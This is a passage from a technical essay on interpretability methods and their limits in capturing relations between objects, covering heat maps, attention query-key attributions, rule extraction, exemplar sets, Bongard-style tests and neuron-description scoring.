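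Numbering the towers is a repair that needs fewer features. With features such as "dot on top in tower 1", two towers need 4,000 features and each further tower adds 2,000. Pictures A and B now have different lists. However, the reader finds out what the dot is standing on by looking for another name that contains "tower 1" and "underneath", which would be impossible if we replaced the names with serial numbers. The repair works for a reader only because each name has three parts (an object, a role and a tower), and it works for later layers only if they have some way of matching features from the same tower.

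Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that giving features internal parts conceded the argument to symbolic theories, because the relations among the parts would be the ones those theories already used. For interpretability, features with internal parts are another possible finding about how a network works. A network could build "dot on top" from a vector for the dot and a matrix or vector for the role, or it could mark the members of each pair with a shared identifier. Either type of code can represent pictures A and B differently. McCoy and colleagues report evidence that language models combine roles and fillers systematically rather than storing each pair as a separate unit.

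### Features with a position

Another objection is that premise 1 ignores where features are active. Transformers and convolutional networks compute features separately at each token, patch or position, so the network as a whole contains a collection of bags, one for each place. If "dot" is active at an upper patch and "square" at a lower one, the network's state differs between the two scenes even if "dot" and "square" are its only features.

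This is correct, so an explanation can lose the arrangement by dropping the positions. Adding up the activity of "dot" across all patches gives 1 for both scenes, even though the activity at individual patches differs between them. Keeping the positions would be an easy improvement but not a complete solution, for several reasons.

If both objects fall within one patch, that patch's vector has to represent both, and the argument applies to it unchanged. Greff and colleagues describe the positions in a convolutional network as "spatial slots", each with room for one object. They observe that methods built on such slots tend to suit objects that are reasonably well separated and roughly the right size. They also note that an object may change slots when it moves, so the network needs another way to keep track of which object is which.

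A list with positions also leaves the comparison to the reader. From "dot at height 7, square at height 4", we can work out that the dot is above the square, that the objects are 3 units apart in height, and that the dot is closer to the top edge of a picture 10 units high. The list does not show which of these facts, if any, the network computes.

A word's position in a sentence is a poor guide to its role. "The dot is on top of the square" and "On top of the square is the dot" describe the same scene with the same words, but "dot" comes before "square" in one and after it in the other. A reader of the list needs to know the grammar as well as the word order, and the network needs some equivalent of that knowledge. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that relational information may be recoverable only from two tokens together, for instance from the difference between their vectors, so an explanation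 that takes one token at a time could miss it.

Finally, some networks have to fit everything into a single vector. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of a recurrent network to reverse lists of letters. One half of the network compresses the list into one vector, and the other half writes the reversed list using only that vector. All ten copies were 100% accurate on lists they had not seen in training. The vector must therefore contain the order of the letters as well as the letters themselves, since there are no positions outside it to supply the order. An explanation that listed only the letters would be incomplete.

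### What follows for networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn went much further than the conclusion at the start of this section, arguing that the mind cannot be a connectionist network, except that a network might implement a symbolic system as a computer's circuits implement a program. Russin and colleagues present this as a dilemma: either networks cannot match people's systematic behaviour, or they match it by implementing a symbolic system and so offer no new theory of the mind.

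Among the many replies, Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the argument depends on connectionism doing without structured representations, when connectionists had made numerous attempts to build them. Russin and colleagues also describe a reply by the philosopher David Chalmers. Everyone in the debate agreed that a network can implement a symbolic system. Such a network still has the basic properties from which Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that networks can't be systematic, so if their inference were valid, a symbolic system implemented this way would not be systematic either.

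Chalmers's reply does not affect the argument about explanations. For example, suppose a network uses four numbers, two for the object on top and two for the object underneath, with dot = (1, 0) and square = (0, 1) as before.

| | Activation vector | Inner product with the "dot" probe (1, 0, 1, 0) | Inner product with the "square" probe (0, 1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1: dot on square | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
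| Scene 2: square on dot | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The network represents the two scenes differently, and a later layer could easily use the difference. Each linear probe also detects its object with perfect accuracy in either role. Yet an explanation based on these two probes is "dot 1, square 1" for both scenes, because the difference between the activation vectors, (1, −1, −1, 1), is at right angles to both probes.

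A list that accounted for the whole activation vector could not have this defect. In the equation for the linear representation hypothesis, the directions and strengths of the features determine the vector, so if two scenes have the same list and nothing is left over, they also have the same vector. The network could not distinguish the scenes at that point. If a network does distinguish them, a list of objects and properties must therefore leave part of its activations unexplained. A complete list would also need features such as "dot on top" in this example, and someone would have to work out what those features mean.

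Researchers can check an explanation for this gap with a pair of inputs in which the two objects swap places. If the network gives different and correct answers to the two inputs but the explanation stays the same, the explanation omits whatever made the answers differ. An explanation that changes between the inputs does not necessarily pass, because the change might have nothing to do with which object is on top. The check also does not show how the network stores the arrangement.

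## Heat maps and attention patterns

Heat maps and attention patterns are different, though both are called "attention maps". A heat map assigns each location in the input one number, usually shown as a colour, that measures how much the location affected the network's output. An attention pattern assigns one number to each ordered pair of positions, measuring how much the first position draws on the second. For a picture cut into 100 patches, a heat map has 100 numbers and the attention pattern of a single head has 10,000. Because it has a number for each pair, an attention pattern can show that two objects are linked, which a heat map can't do with a separate number for each location.

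### What a heat map leaves open

Researchers compute heat maps in several ways. A saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activations of a convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations for the input with those for a reference input. LIME divides the picture into regions, hides random subsets of them, and fits a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which regions are visible. A region's weight in the formula serves as its importance score.

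Suppose three classifiers all output 1 (yes) for scene 1, where the dot is on top of the square. The first outputs 1 whenever a dot and a square are present, the second when they are near each other, and the third when the dot is above the square.

| Picture | Both present | Near each other | Dot above square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dot removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
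| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Objects swapped | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square moved far below the dot | 1 | 0 | 1 |

LIME switches regions off but never moves them, so it only uses pictures like those in the first four rows, where the classifiers agree. A linear formula fitted to those four rows gives the dot and the square a weight of 0.5 each, whichever classifier we explain. Gradient-based maps can differ between the three classifiers because they depend on how each network computes its answer. But a map that marks the dot and the square doesn't show why both matter.

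Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, make the same argument with coloured blocks. A map that highlights a green block and a blue block doesn't show whether the classifier just needs both blocks to be present or needs the green one to be on the blue one. They add that highlighting an eye doesn't show whether it matters that the eye is wide open, and that a map generally can't show that the absence of an object matters.

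We could swap the objects and make a second map. For the "above" classifier, LIME's weights would drop to zero, because the output is now 0 whatever we remove. This change shows that order matters, but we could learn that from the classifier's output on the swapped picture alone.

### Two experiments with XOR

A relation depends on two things jointly, and so does a simpler property, the exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. *Model independent feature attributions* points out that if each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, the XOR is statistically independent of either condition alone, even though the two together determine it.

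Liu, Zeng and Gifford built an XOR into artificial DNA in *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (2019). They generated 100,000 sequences containing some or all of three short patterns (CAGGTC, GCTCAT and CGCTTG) at random positions. They labeled a sequence positive if it contained CAGGTC and exactly one of the other two. They then added 20,000 random sequences as negatives and trained a small convolutional network. Given one positive and one negative test sequence, the network scored the positive higher about 98.5% of the time.

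They then used DeepLIFT and two gradient-based methods to make heat maps of example sequences that the network had classified correctly. In a positive sequence with CAGGTC and GCTCAT, the maps highlighted both patterns but could not show that CGCTTG mattered too, because it wasn't in the sequence. In a negative sequence with all three patterns, each method gave the patterns scores of the same sign, so the maps didn't show that GCTCAT and CGCTTG cancel each other out. The gradient-based methods even gave a negative score to CAGGTC, which every positive sequence contains.

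Some algebra explains part of this. Let a, b and c be 1 if GCTCAT, CGCTTG and CAGGTC are present, and 0 if they are absent. The correct label is then

y = c(a + b − 2ab).

When all three patterns are present, the slope of y is −1 in a and −1 in b, because removing either pattern would make the sequence positive. A map with −1 at both patterns would be correct, but it would be equally correct for a network that subtracted a point for each pattern separately. The term −2ab makes the rule an XOR, and a map cannot show this term because it depends on two locations together. The formula does not explain the negative score for CAGGTC, since the slope in c is 0 here. Liu and colleagues take that score as a sign that the methods are unstable when the logic is complex.

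The network had learned the interaction between the two patterns, GCTCAT and CGCTTG. Liu and colleagues' own method searches an inner layer for activations that give the positive class a high score, starting from ten random points. The filters for the two patterns consistently had opposite signs, as expected if only one of the patterns should be present.

This evidence is limited because the study shows maps for example sequences and gives no failure rate. An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Maximum entropy methods for extracting the learned features of deep neural networks*, Finnegan and Song (2017) trained networks on the 16 possible pairs of DNA letters. A pair was positive if it met exactly one of two conditions: the first letter was A or T, or the second was G. Finnegan and Song also report that saliency maps and DeepLIFT had difficulty.

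### Scores for pairs of locations

An obvious remedy is to give scores to pairs of locations as well. A simple pair score compares four versions of the input:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

The pair score is zero if the two parts contribute separately. For GCTCAT and CGCTTG, with CAGGTC present, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, the coefficient that the heat map could not show. For two patterns that must both be present, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Pair scores therefore distinguish an XOR from an "and".

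Published methods adapt this idea to trained networks. Integrated Hessians computes pair scores from second derivatives. BiLRP explains why a network judged two inputs similar by scoring pairs of parts, one from each input. The number of scores grows quickly with the size of the input, and a picture of 10,000 pixels has about 50 million pairs of pixels.

However, pair scores do not identify the relation between the objects. In the table of three classifiers, the interaction between the dot and the square is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in every column. The score shows that the objects matter together, but it is the same whether the classifier detects "near", "above" or just the presence of both objects. To tell these classifiers apart, we have to move the objects.

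### What an attention pattern shows

An attention head derives its weights from a score for each pair of positions. For a receiving position t (the query) and a source position i (the key), it computes the score from their activation vectors:

s(t, i) = xₜᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xᵢ

W_Q and W_K are matrices learned in training. Softmax exponentiates the scores for each query and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, uses "QK condition" for where information moves to and from, and "OV condition" for what information moves.

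Suppose that in scene 1, the square's patch gives a weight of 0.9 to the dot's patch. We learn that this head moves information from the dot to the square, which no heat map would show. But we can't tell from the weight why the patches matched. The head may respond to dots when the query is a square, or to anything in the upper half of the picture. We also don't know what the head copied, which could be the dot's colour, shape or height.

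In most language models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the direction of an attention link depends on word order, not on the direction of the relation. In "the dot is above the square", information can move from "dot" to "square" but not back. In "the square is below the dot", which describes the same scene, it can move only from "square" to "dot".

Looking at one head at a time can also mislead. Jermyn and colleagues trained a sparse model of an attention layer in which each feature could use a combination of heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They take this as evidence that attention features are spread across heads.

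### Expanding an attention score into pairs of features

To find out why two positions matched, we can replace each activation vector in the score with its sum of features. If the query's vector is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … and the key's vector is b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …, multiplying out gives

s(t, i) = Σⱼ Σₖ aⱼ bₖ Mⱼₖ, where Mⱼₖ = vⱼᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K vₖ.

Each term pairs one feature of the query with one feature of the key. The number Mⱼₖ depends only on the head's weights and the feature directions, so it is the same for every input. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call the terms QK attributions in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their version also has terms for a constant bias and for the part of each vector that the features don't explain.

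For example, suppose the square's patch has the features "square" (strength 1) and "lower half" (strength 2), and the dot's patch has "dot" (strength 1) and "upper half" (strength 2). Two heads could have these terms:

| Query feature, key feature | Product of strengths | M in head A | Term in head A | M in head B | Term in head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| square, dot | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| square, upper half | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
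| lower half, dot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lower half, upper half | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Score** | | | **4** | | **4** |

Both heads give this pair of patches a score of 4, and only the terms of the score show how the heads differ. If a star replaces the dot and a ring replaces the square, head A's score falls to 0 and head B's stays at 4. Head B still works with new objects, but it doesn't compute "above". It combines two position detectors, so its score falls to 0 if the whole scene moves into the upper half of the picture.

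A head could come closer with a feature whose strength is an object's height, h. Together with the constant terms, this feature could produce the score h(key) − h(query), which is positive when the key is higher. But softmax depends only on the differences between a query's scores. The query's height lowers them all equally, so it cancels out, and the head would attend most to the highest object in the picture, whether or not it was above the query. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that their method explains scores, but the attention pattern results from competition between positions. They have no automatic way to find the important reasons why a head did not attend elsewhere.

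The expansion can also be very long, since 1,000 features form a million pairs. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, study a shorter alternative, singular value decomposition, which rewrites a head's query-key matrix as a short sum of terms, each pairing one query direction with one key direction. In a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, they trained a head to respond to 20 pairs of features, and the directions lined up with those features. The true features of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, are unknown, so for these models they could confirm only an indirect prediction, that attention scores break down into few terms.

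### Query-key attribution in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues applied the expansion to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their earlier method produced graphs of how features influence one another but treated attention patterns as fixed. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph showed a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer. This shows that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to the first "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model attended there.

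The QK attributions showed that the relevant heads responded to names in general and, more specifically, to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers then removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, without changing what the heads copied. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

Even simple matches can have several independent causes. When the aunt was called Mary Sue and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" at the query matched features for "the token after Mary" at the key. Separately, the aunt-or-uncle features at the two positions matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little.

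In the example most like a relation, the model is asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and answers "Yes". When "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". In both cases, the features at "banana" that fed into the answer were mostly generic ones for nouns, which did not explain the difference. The two cases differed in which heads carried the information. In one group, which the researchers call concordance heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score and the pair "red" and "banana" lowered it. In another group, the discordance heads, the effects were reversed.

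To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, only on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly when the model checked sums. For "18+5=23", a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 matched the "5" in the sum. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reversed the effects on the two groups of heads.

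These heads seem to compute whether a stated property fits, which neither "yellow" nor "banana" determines alone. The model uses them for both colours and sums, which is a modest success on the substitution test. But the evidence is a few examples, and a property fitting is a different kind of relation from one object being above another. Kamath and colleagues list the binding of properties to entities among the applications they still want to study. They also left for later work the effect of word position, which would matter if, for instance, a text mentioned several people with titles and the model had to pick the most recent.

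### Rules for attention features

QK attributions explain one prompt at a time. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that describe a feature in general. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and tried to use features of the head's input to predict when each output feature would be active.

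Their basic rule is a skip-gram, such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", which applies when a token with the first feature comes somewhere before a token with the second. The rule requires both the attention score Mⱼₖ for the two features, described above, and a value score to be positive. The value score measures how much the earlier token's feature promotes the output feature once the head has copied it. One first-layer feature was active mainly when "then" followed an earlier "If", and a single skip-gram rule explained most of its behaviour.

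The researchers tested 100 randomly chosen features for each head. They report that around 100 skip-gram rules are enough to describe most of the features well. The fit was generally worse in later layers.

Some features also needed absence rules, in which a distracting word draws attention away and suppresses the output. One feature was active at the end of web addresses unless they contained "twitter". Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect in the first layer by inserting distracting words, and the features weakened as they added more copies. It is unclear how common these rules are, because the paper's figures range from over a quarter of features to a majority. The researchers also found a few features that depended on how often a word occurred.

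A skip-gram rule has two slots in a fixed order, so "[dot] … [square]" fits "the dot is on the square" but not "the square is on the dot". The rule distinguishes these sentences only by word order, and it also fits "the dot is under the square". A rule for the relation would need a third slot for the preposition. Friedman and colleagues expect such longer rules in later layers, where their current rules work less well.

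They also assume the feature that attracts attention is the one whose content matters, but they give a counterexample. An output feature might be active when the previous token is an adjective. The head would then find that token by its position and copy information about its meaning, so the two scores would depend on different features.

### Rules about objects in pictures

For image networks, a group at the University of Bamberg has tried to state relations in symbols. Its methods use inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that starts from examples, counterexamples and facts about each one. A program such as Aleph then searches for logical rules that cover the examples and exclude the counterexamples.

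LIME-Aleph (Rabold et al., 2019) explains one picture at a time. LIME first selects the most important regions, and the method records their colours and the spatial relations between them. For each relation, it swaps the two regions and runs the classifier again. Swapped pictures that the classifier still accepts become examples, the others become counterexamples, and Aleph searches for a rule that separates them. Because the method moves regions instead of deleting them, it can distinguish a classifier that only needs both regions to be present from one that needs the first to be above the second.

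The researchers tested the method on small pictures of coloured squares on a grid. A network learned to recognise pictures with a green square to the left of a blue one, with 93.5% accuracy. Aleph derived exactly that rule from one picture and its swapped versions. A second network learned to recognise a kind of tower with a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square above it in either order. Aleph's rule for this network required only that the cyan square not be at the bottom, and it classified only 9 of 11 pictures correctly. The researchers call this rule too general.

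In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021), Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid looked for a rule that describes a network's behaviour on all pictures. Three networks learned to tell normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. Both kinds of picture contain the same parts, so listing the parts can't explain how a network tells them apart. The researchers trained detectors for the three parts on the networks' inner layers, computed spatial relations from the detected positions, and used Aleph, an inductive logic programming system, to learn rules from them. For one network, the rule was that a face has a nose above a mouth and another part above the nose. The rules agreed with the three networks on 99.05% to 99.75% of 1,998 test pictures.

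These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Each network was over 99% accurate, so any rule that sorted the pictures correctly would agree with the network over 99% of the time, regardless of how it worked. The parts of the normal faces were also in their original places, so position detectors for the nose and the mouth could give the same answers. A move test would help rule this out.

*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) describes CoReX, a later method from the same university that doesn't need a trained detector for each part. CoReX treats each filter in a network's last convolutional layer as a possible concept, and people can name the concepts by looking at examples. Finzel and colleagues tested it on the rearranged faces, photographs of women and men, teapots and vases, and healthy and cancerous tissue. Its rules matched the networks'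 classifications on 98.6% to 100% of pictures. One rule classifies an object as a teapot if its spout is to the right of its handle, which is true only of teapots that face right.

Finzel and colleagues also checked whether the networks used the concepts in the rules. They first switched off the filters that seemed irrelevant, then also the filters that appeared in the rules, and measured the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy and is at most 1. On test pictures of faces, F1 was 0.99 after the first step and 0.67 after the second. It stayed at 1.00 for teapots and vases, and at 0.94 for tissue. So the concepts in the rules were important for the faces, but apparently dispensable in some other cases. They conclude that the spatial arrangement of the concepts also contributes to the networks' performance. But switching off a filter removes a concept altogether, so this test can't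 show whether the concept's position relative to another mattered.

In a study with bird photographs, four people with birding experience ranked explanations by usefulness. They preferred CoReX's combination of heat maps and rules to either on its own. But their agreement was low overall (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and much lower for blackbirds (0.18) than for sparrows (0.70).

All three methods can only express relations that someone has defined in advance. LIME-Aleph used three colours and six spatial relations, the 2021 method used three parts of the face and a few directions, and CoReX uses fixed sets of directions, distances and types of overlap. None of these vocabularies includes symmetry. If a network recognised faces by their symmetry, Aleph might still find a rule about noses and mouths that matched the network's output on nearly every picture. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid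 suggest learning the relations from examples when people can't define them in advance.

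## Exemplar sets and the descriptions drawn from them

An exemplar set consists of inputs, so it isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary like the rules that CoReX learns. To build one, researchers run a network on a large collection of pictures or texts, record how strongly one unit responds to each, and keep the top-ranked inputs. The unit may be a neuron, a filter or a direction from a sparse autoencoder. If the top pictures share an arrangement, a reader can see it, even if nobody has a word for it. But the pictures usually share many other things too, and any of them could be activating the unit.

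### From top inputs to a label

A person or a language model then writes down what the inputs have in common. For pictures, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes MILAN, which trains a small network to describe a neuron's top inputs. For text, a large language model usually writes the description, often using weaker examples as well. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model receives up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's other non-zero activations.

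The instructions can favour some kinds of description over others. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to filter descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. The model receives a description and a set of activating texts with the most active words marked. It gives the top consistency score when nearly all the marked words express "the same clear local property", and it has to draw its evidence from close to those words. This suits a feature for city names. But the filter could reject a correct description of a relation between two words at opposite ends of a sentence, because the relation isn't a local property of either word.

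### Five descriptions of the same sixteen pictures

Suppose the sixteen pictures that activate a unit most all show a small dot in the upper half, a short way above an upright shape such as a bar or a narrow triangle. At least five descriptions fit all sixteen. Five further pictures tell them apart:

| Picture | Contains a dot | Dot in the upper half | Small thing above large thing | Letter i | Dot above a shape |
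|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the sixteen | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dot and shape swapped, dot in the lower half | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Dot alone in the upper half | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Whole scene moved into the lower half | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Small star above a wide box | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Large dot in the upper half, above a small square | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

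No two columns are the same, so if one of the five descriptions is right, the unit's responses to these pictures will show which.

Suppose the right description is "dot above a shape". The swapped picture, the lone dot and the star then leave the unit inactive. They rank at the bottom, so a list of top inputs will omit them even if the collection contains thousands of similar pictures. The moved scene and the large dot activate the unit and could appear among the top inputs, but only if the collection includes such pictures.

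"Contains a dot" is the hardest wrong description to rule out because it is true of every picture that activates the unit. More activating pictures can rule out a description that is too narrow, such as "letter i", but ruling out one that is too broad requires a picture that fits the description and does not activate the unit.

Whether the lack of swapped pictures in the top sixteen is enough evidence that the unit responds to the arrangement depends on how common swapped pictures are in the whole collection. If the unit ignores the arrangement and half the dots in the collection are below a shape, the chance that all sixteen top pictures have the dot above is 1 in 65,536. If it ignores the arrangement but 95% of the dots are above a shape, the chance is 44%. An exemplar set shows only the top of the collection, so a reader can't judge the evidence from it alone.

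### Bongard problems

The hundred puzzles in Mikhail Bongard's 1970 book *Pattern Recognition* suggest a better format. Each has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver must state what distinguishes the two sides. A rule must hold for all six pictures on its own side and for none on the other, as *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2024) explains.

An explanation of a unit could have the same form, with pictures that activate it on the left and pictures that don't on the right. For the "dot above a shape" unit, the left side should include the moved scene and the large dot, which rules out "letter i". The right side should include the swapped picture, which rules out "contains a dot"; the lone dot, which rules out "dot in the upper half"; and the star, which rules out "small thing above large thing".

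The pictures on the right have to be near misses. Six random photographs without dots, letters or stacked objects would not rule out any of the five descriptions, because all five already exclude them. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) note in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* that even a well-chosen set can fit more than one rule. Units also respond with varying strength, so someone has to decide how strong a response must be to count as active.

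A describer can be given good examples and still fail to find the rule. Wüst and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on 100 puzzles. The best, OpenAI's o1, solved 43 when it had to write the rule itself, 57 when it could choose from a list of all the rules, and 91 when it could choose from ten. People averaged about 47. The models failed even on a puzzle in which the shapes were on the right of each picture in one set and on the left in the other. A system that labels units faces the hardest version of this task because it isn't given a list that contains the right answer.

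Langenfeld and colleagues later raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 44 to 51 by having it propose several rules and test them, partly with short programs. Their system still failed some relational puzzles that people solved, including "triangle on top of circle", which depends on seeing which shape is in front, and a triangle on the concave side of an arc. Models had matched people on earlier puzzles about triangles and about concave shapes, but on the second puzzle the system never proposed the rule that combined them. Newer models probably do better, but this type of mistake matters for exemplar sets because a describer that names the parts and misses the arrangement produces a single-feature explanation.

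### Labels and formulas for image units

Researchers can avoid open-ended descriptions by matching each unit to existing labels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Network Dissection* (2017), using Broden, a collection of pictures that people had labelled in detail with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, the researchers marked the places in all the pictures where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They compared this region with the one covered by each label, using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. The unit received the label with the highest IoU, provided it was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.04 share less than 8% of their pixels.

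IoU improves on an exemplar set by penalizing a label wherever it applies but the unit is inactive. Bau and colleagues still used exemplar sets to check the labels. Raters saw 15 pictures with the most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

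Bau and colleagues' collection was unsuited to finding relational features. When they merged labels from several sources, they dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". With labels like these, a unit that responds to a dot above a shape could at best be labelled "dot".

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced single labels with formulas that use AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The search adds one label at a time and keeps the ten best formulas at each length. Allowing up to ten labels raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. One unit previously labelled "bullring" responded to many kinds of sports field. Mu and Andreas examined 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated things.

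Combining object labels with AND, OR and NOT can't express a relation between objects, because whether a formula is true at a pixel depends only on that pixel's labels. When the dot and the square swap places, the dot's pixels are still labelled "dot", so any formula that marks the dot in scene 1 also marks it in scene 2. "Dot AND square" marks nothing, because no pixel belongs to both objects. If we apply it to whole pictures instead, it is true of both scenes. Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW for future work.

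When the vocabulary lacks the right concept, the search can still return a formula that looks informative. Mu and Andreas found one unit that seemed to detect vertical rails, which had no label, and its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Similarly, a unit that detects an arrangement of objects could get a formula that lists objects often found in that arrangement.

A formula can include a relation if someone adds that relation to the vocabulary. Mu and Andreas did this for a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They defined a concept for two sentences that share more than 75% of their words, and it appeared in the formula for one neuron. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) lists relative position among the relations that researchers have since tried for image units. Even with a suitable vocabulary, the search may miss the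 best formula. In four image networks, the same paper found formulas that matched better than the earlier ones in 9% to 39% of cases. The formulas also describe only a unit's highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) addresses this limitation by covering a wider range of activations.

### An illusion in BERT

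The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest a clear meaning that disappears when researchers use a different dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

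To see how common this was, the researchers ranked about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top tens and which were random samples. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten sets, compared with 14% of the random samples. But each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The top sentences for random directions in activation space had patterns about as often (82%), so a clear pattern is not evidence that a direction is special to the network.

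Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, with similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, and so alike. In a different collection, a different group of neighbours will be furthest along the same direction.

Bau and colleagues got the opposite result for random directions. When they replaced the units in one layer of an image network with random mixtures of those units, the layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. The networks were very different, which may explain some of the disagreement. The tests also differed in difficulty, since Network Dissection compares a unit with a label across a whole collection of images, whereas the BERT annotators only had to find something that ten sentences shared.

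The sample was small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), but the recommendation to use several collections seems sound. A second collection would help with the sixteen pictures if it showed dots below shapes as often as above them. If dots were nearly always on top in both collections, the description "contains a dot" could still fit both.

### How to score a description

The choice of test inputs also matters when researchers evaluate a finished description. They often show raters a unit's top inputs and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that the description covers. For a unit that responds to pets, "animal" gets the same perfect recall as "pet".

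The dot example works the same way. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures, of which 20 show a dot above a shape, 20 show a dot below a shape and 960 have no dot. The unit responds only to the 20 with a dot above the shape. "Contains a dot" then has a recall of 20/20, the same as the correct description. Its precision, the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the unit, is only 20/40, and so is its IoU. Its accuracy is still 98%, because it is right about 980 of the 1,000 pictures.

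Oikarinen and colleagues used this idea to test 18 scoring methods. In the first test, they took a correct label, added it to random inputs until twice as many carried it, and checked whether the score fell. Recall never fell. In the second, they removed half of the correct labels and again checked for a drop. Only five methods passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve.

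Even a good scoring method can fail on the wrong sample. Researchers often save effort by testing on the top inputs plus some random ones. Correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of units on full data, but for only 60% on a sample of this type. The dot example shows why. If we test "contains a dot" on the 20 activating pictures and 20 random inactive ones, about two-thirds of such samples contain no picture with a dot below a shape, so the description gets a perfect score. If all 20 inactive pictures have a dot below a shape, the description is wrong on half the sample. No scoring method can distinguish two descriptions if the collection has no pictures on which they differ.

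Recent evaluations have begun to use harder negatives. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a second language model predicts whether a feature is active on a text from only the text and the feature's description. Some of the inactive texts are random, and others are harder because they activate another feature with a similar direction. The harder texts should expose descriptions that are slightly too broad. But this procedure selects a swapped sentence only if it activates a similar feature.

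*CE-Bench* (2025) looks for units whose average activation changes between paired stories that describe the same subject in contrasting ways. It scores the sparse autoencoder as a whole and does not test any written description. The stories are meant to differ in things such as the subject's attributes, but two stories with the same characters in exchanged roles would also fit the design.

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to relational features because it labels spatial features in a vision-language model. The describer writes one sentence based on up to five top samples. The researchers then test the sentence on other activating samples and on random negatives from a set of questions about pictures. In early results, also showing the describer attention heat maps typically raised F1 by about 0.2. Because the random negatives may have nothing to do with position,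 a description such as "questions about where things are" could score well for a feature that responds only to "above".

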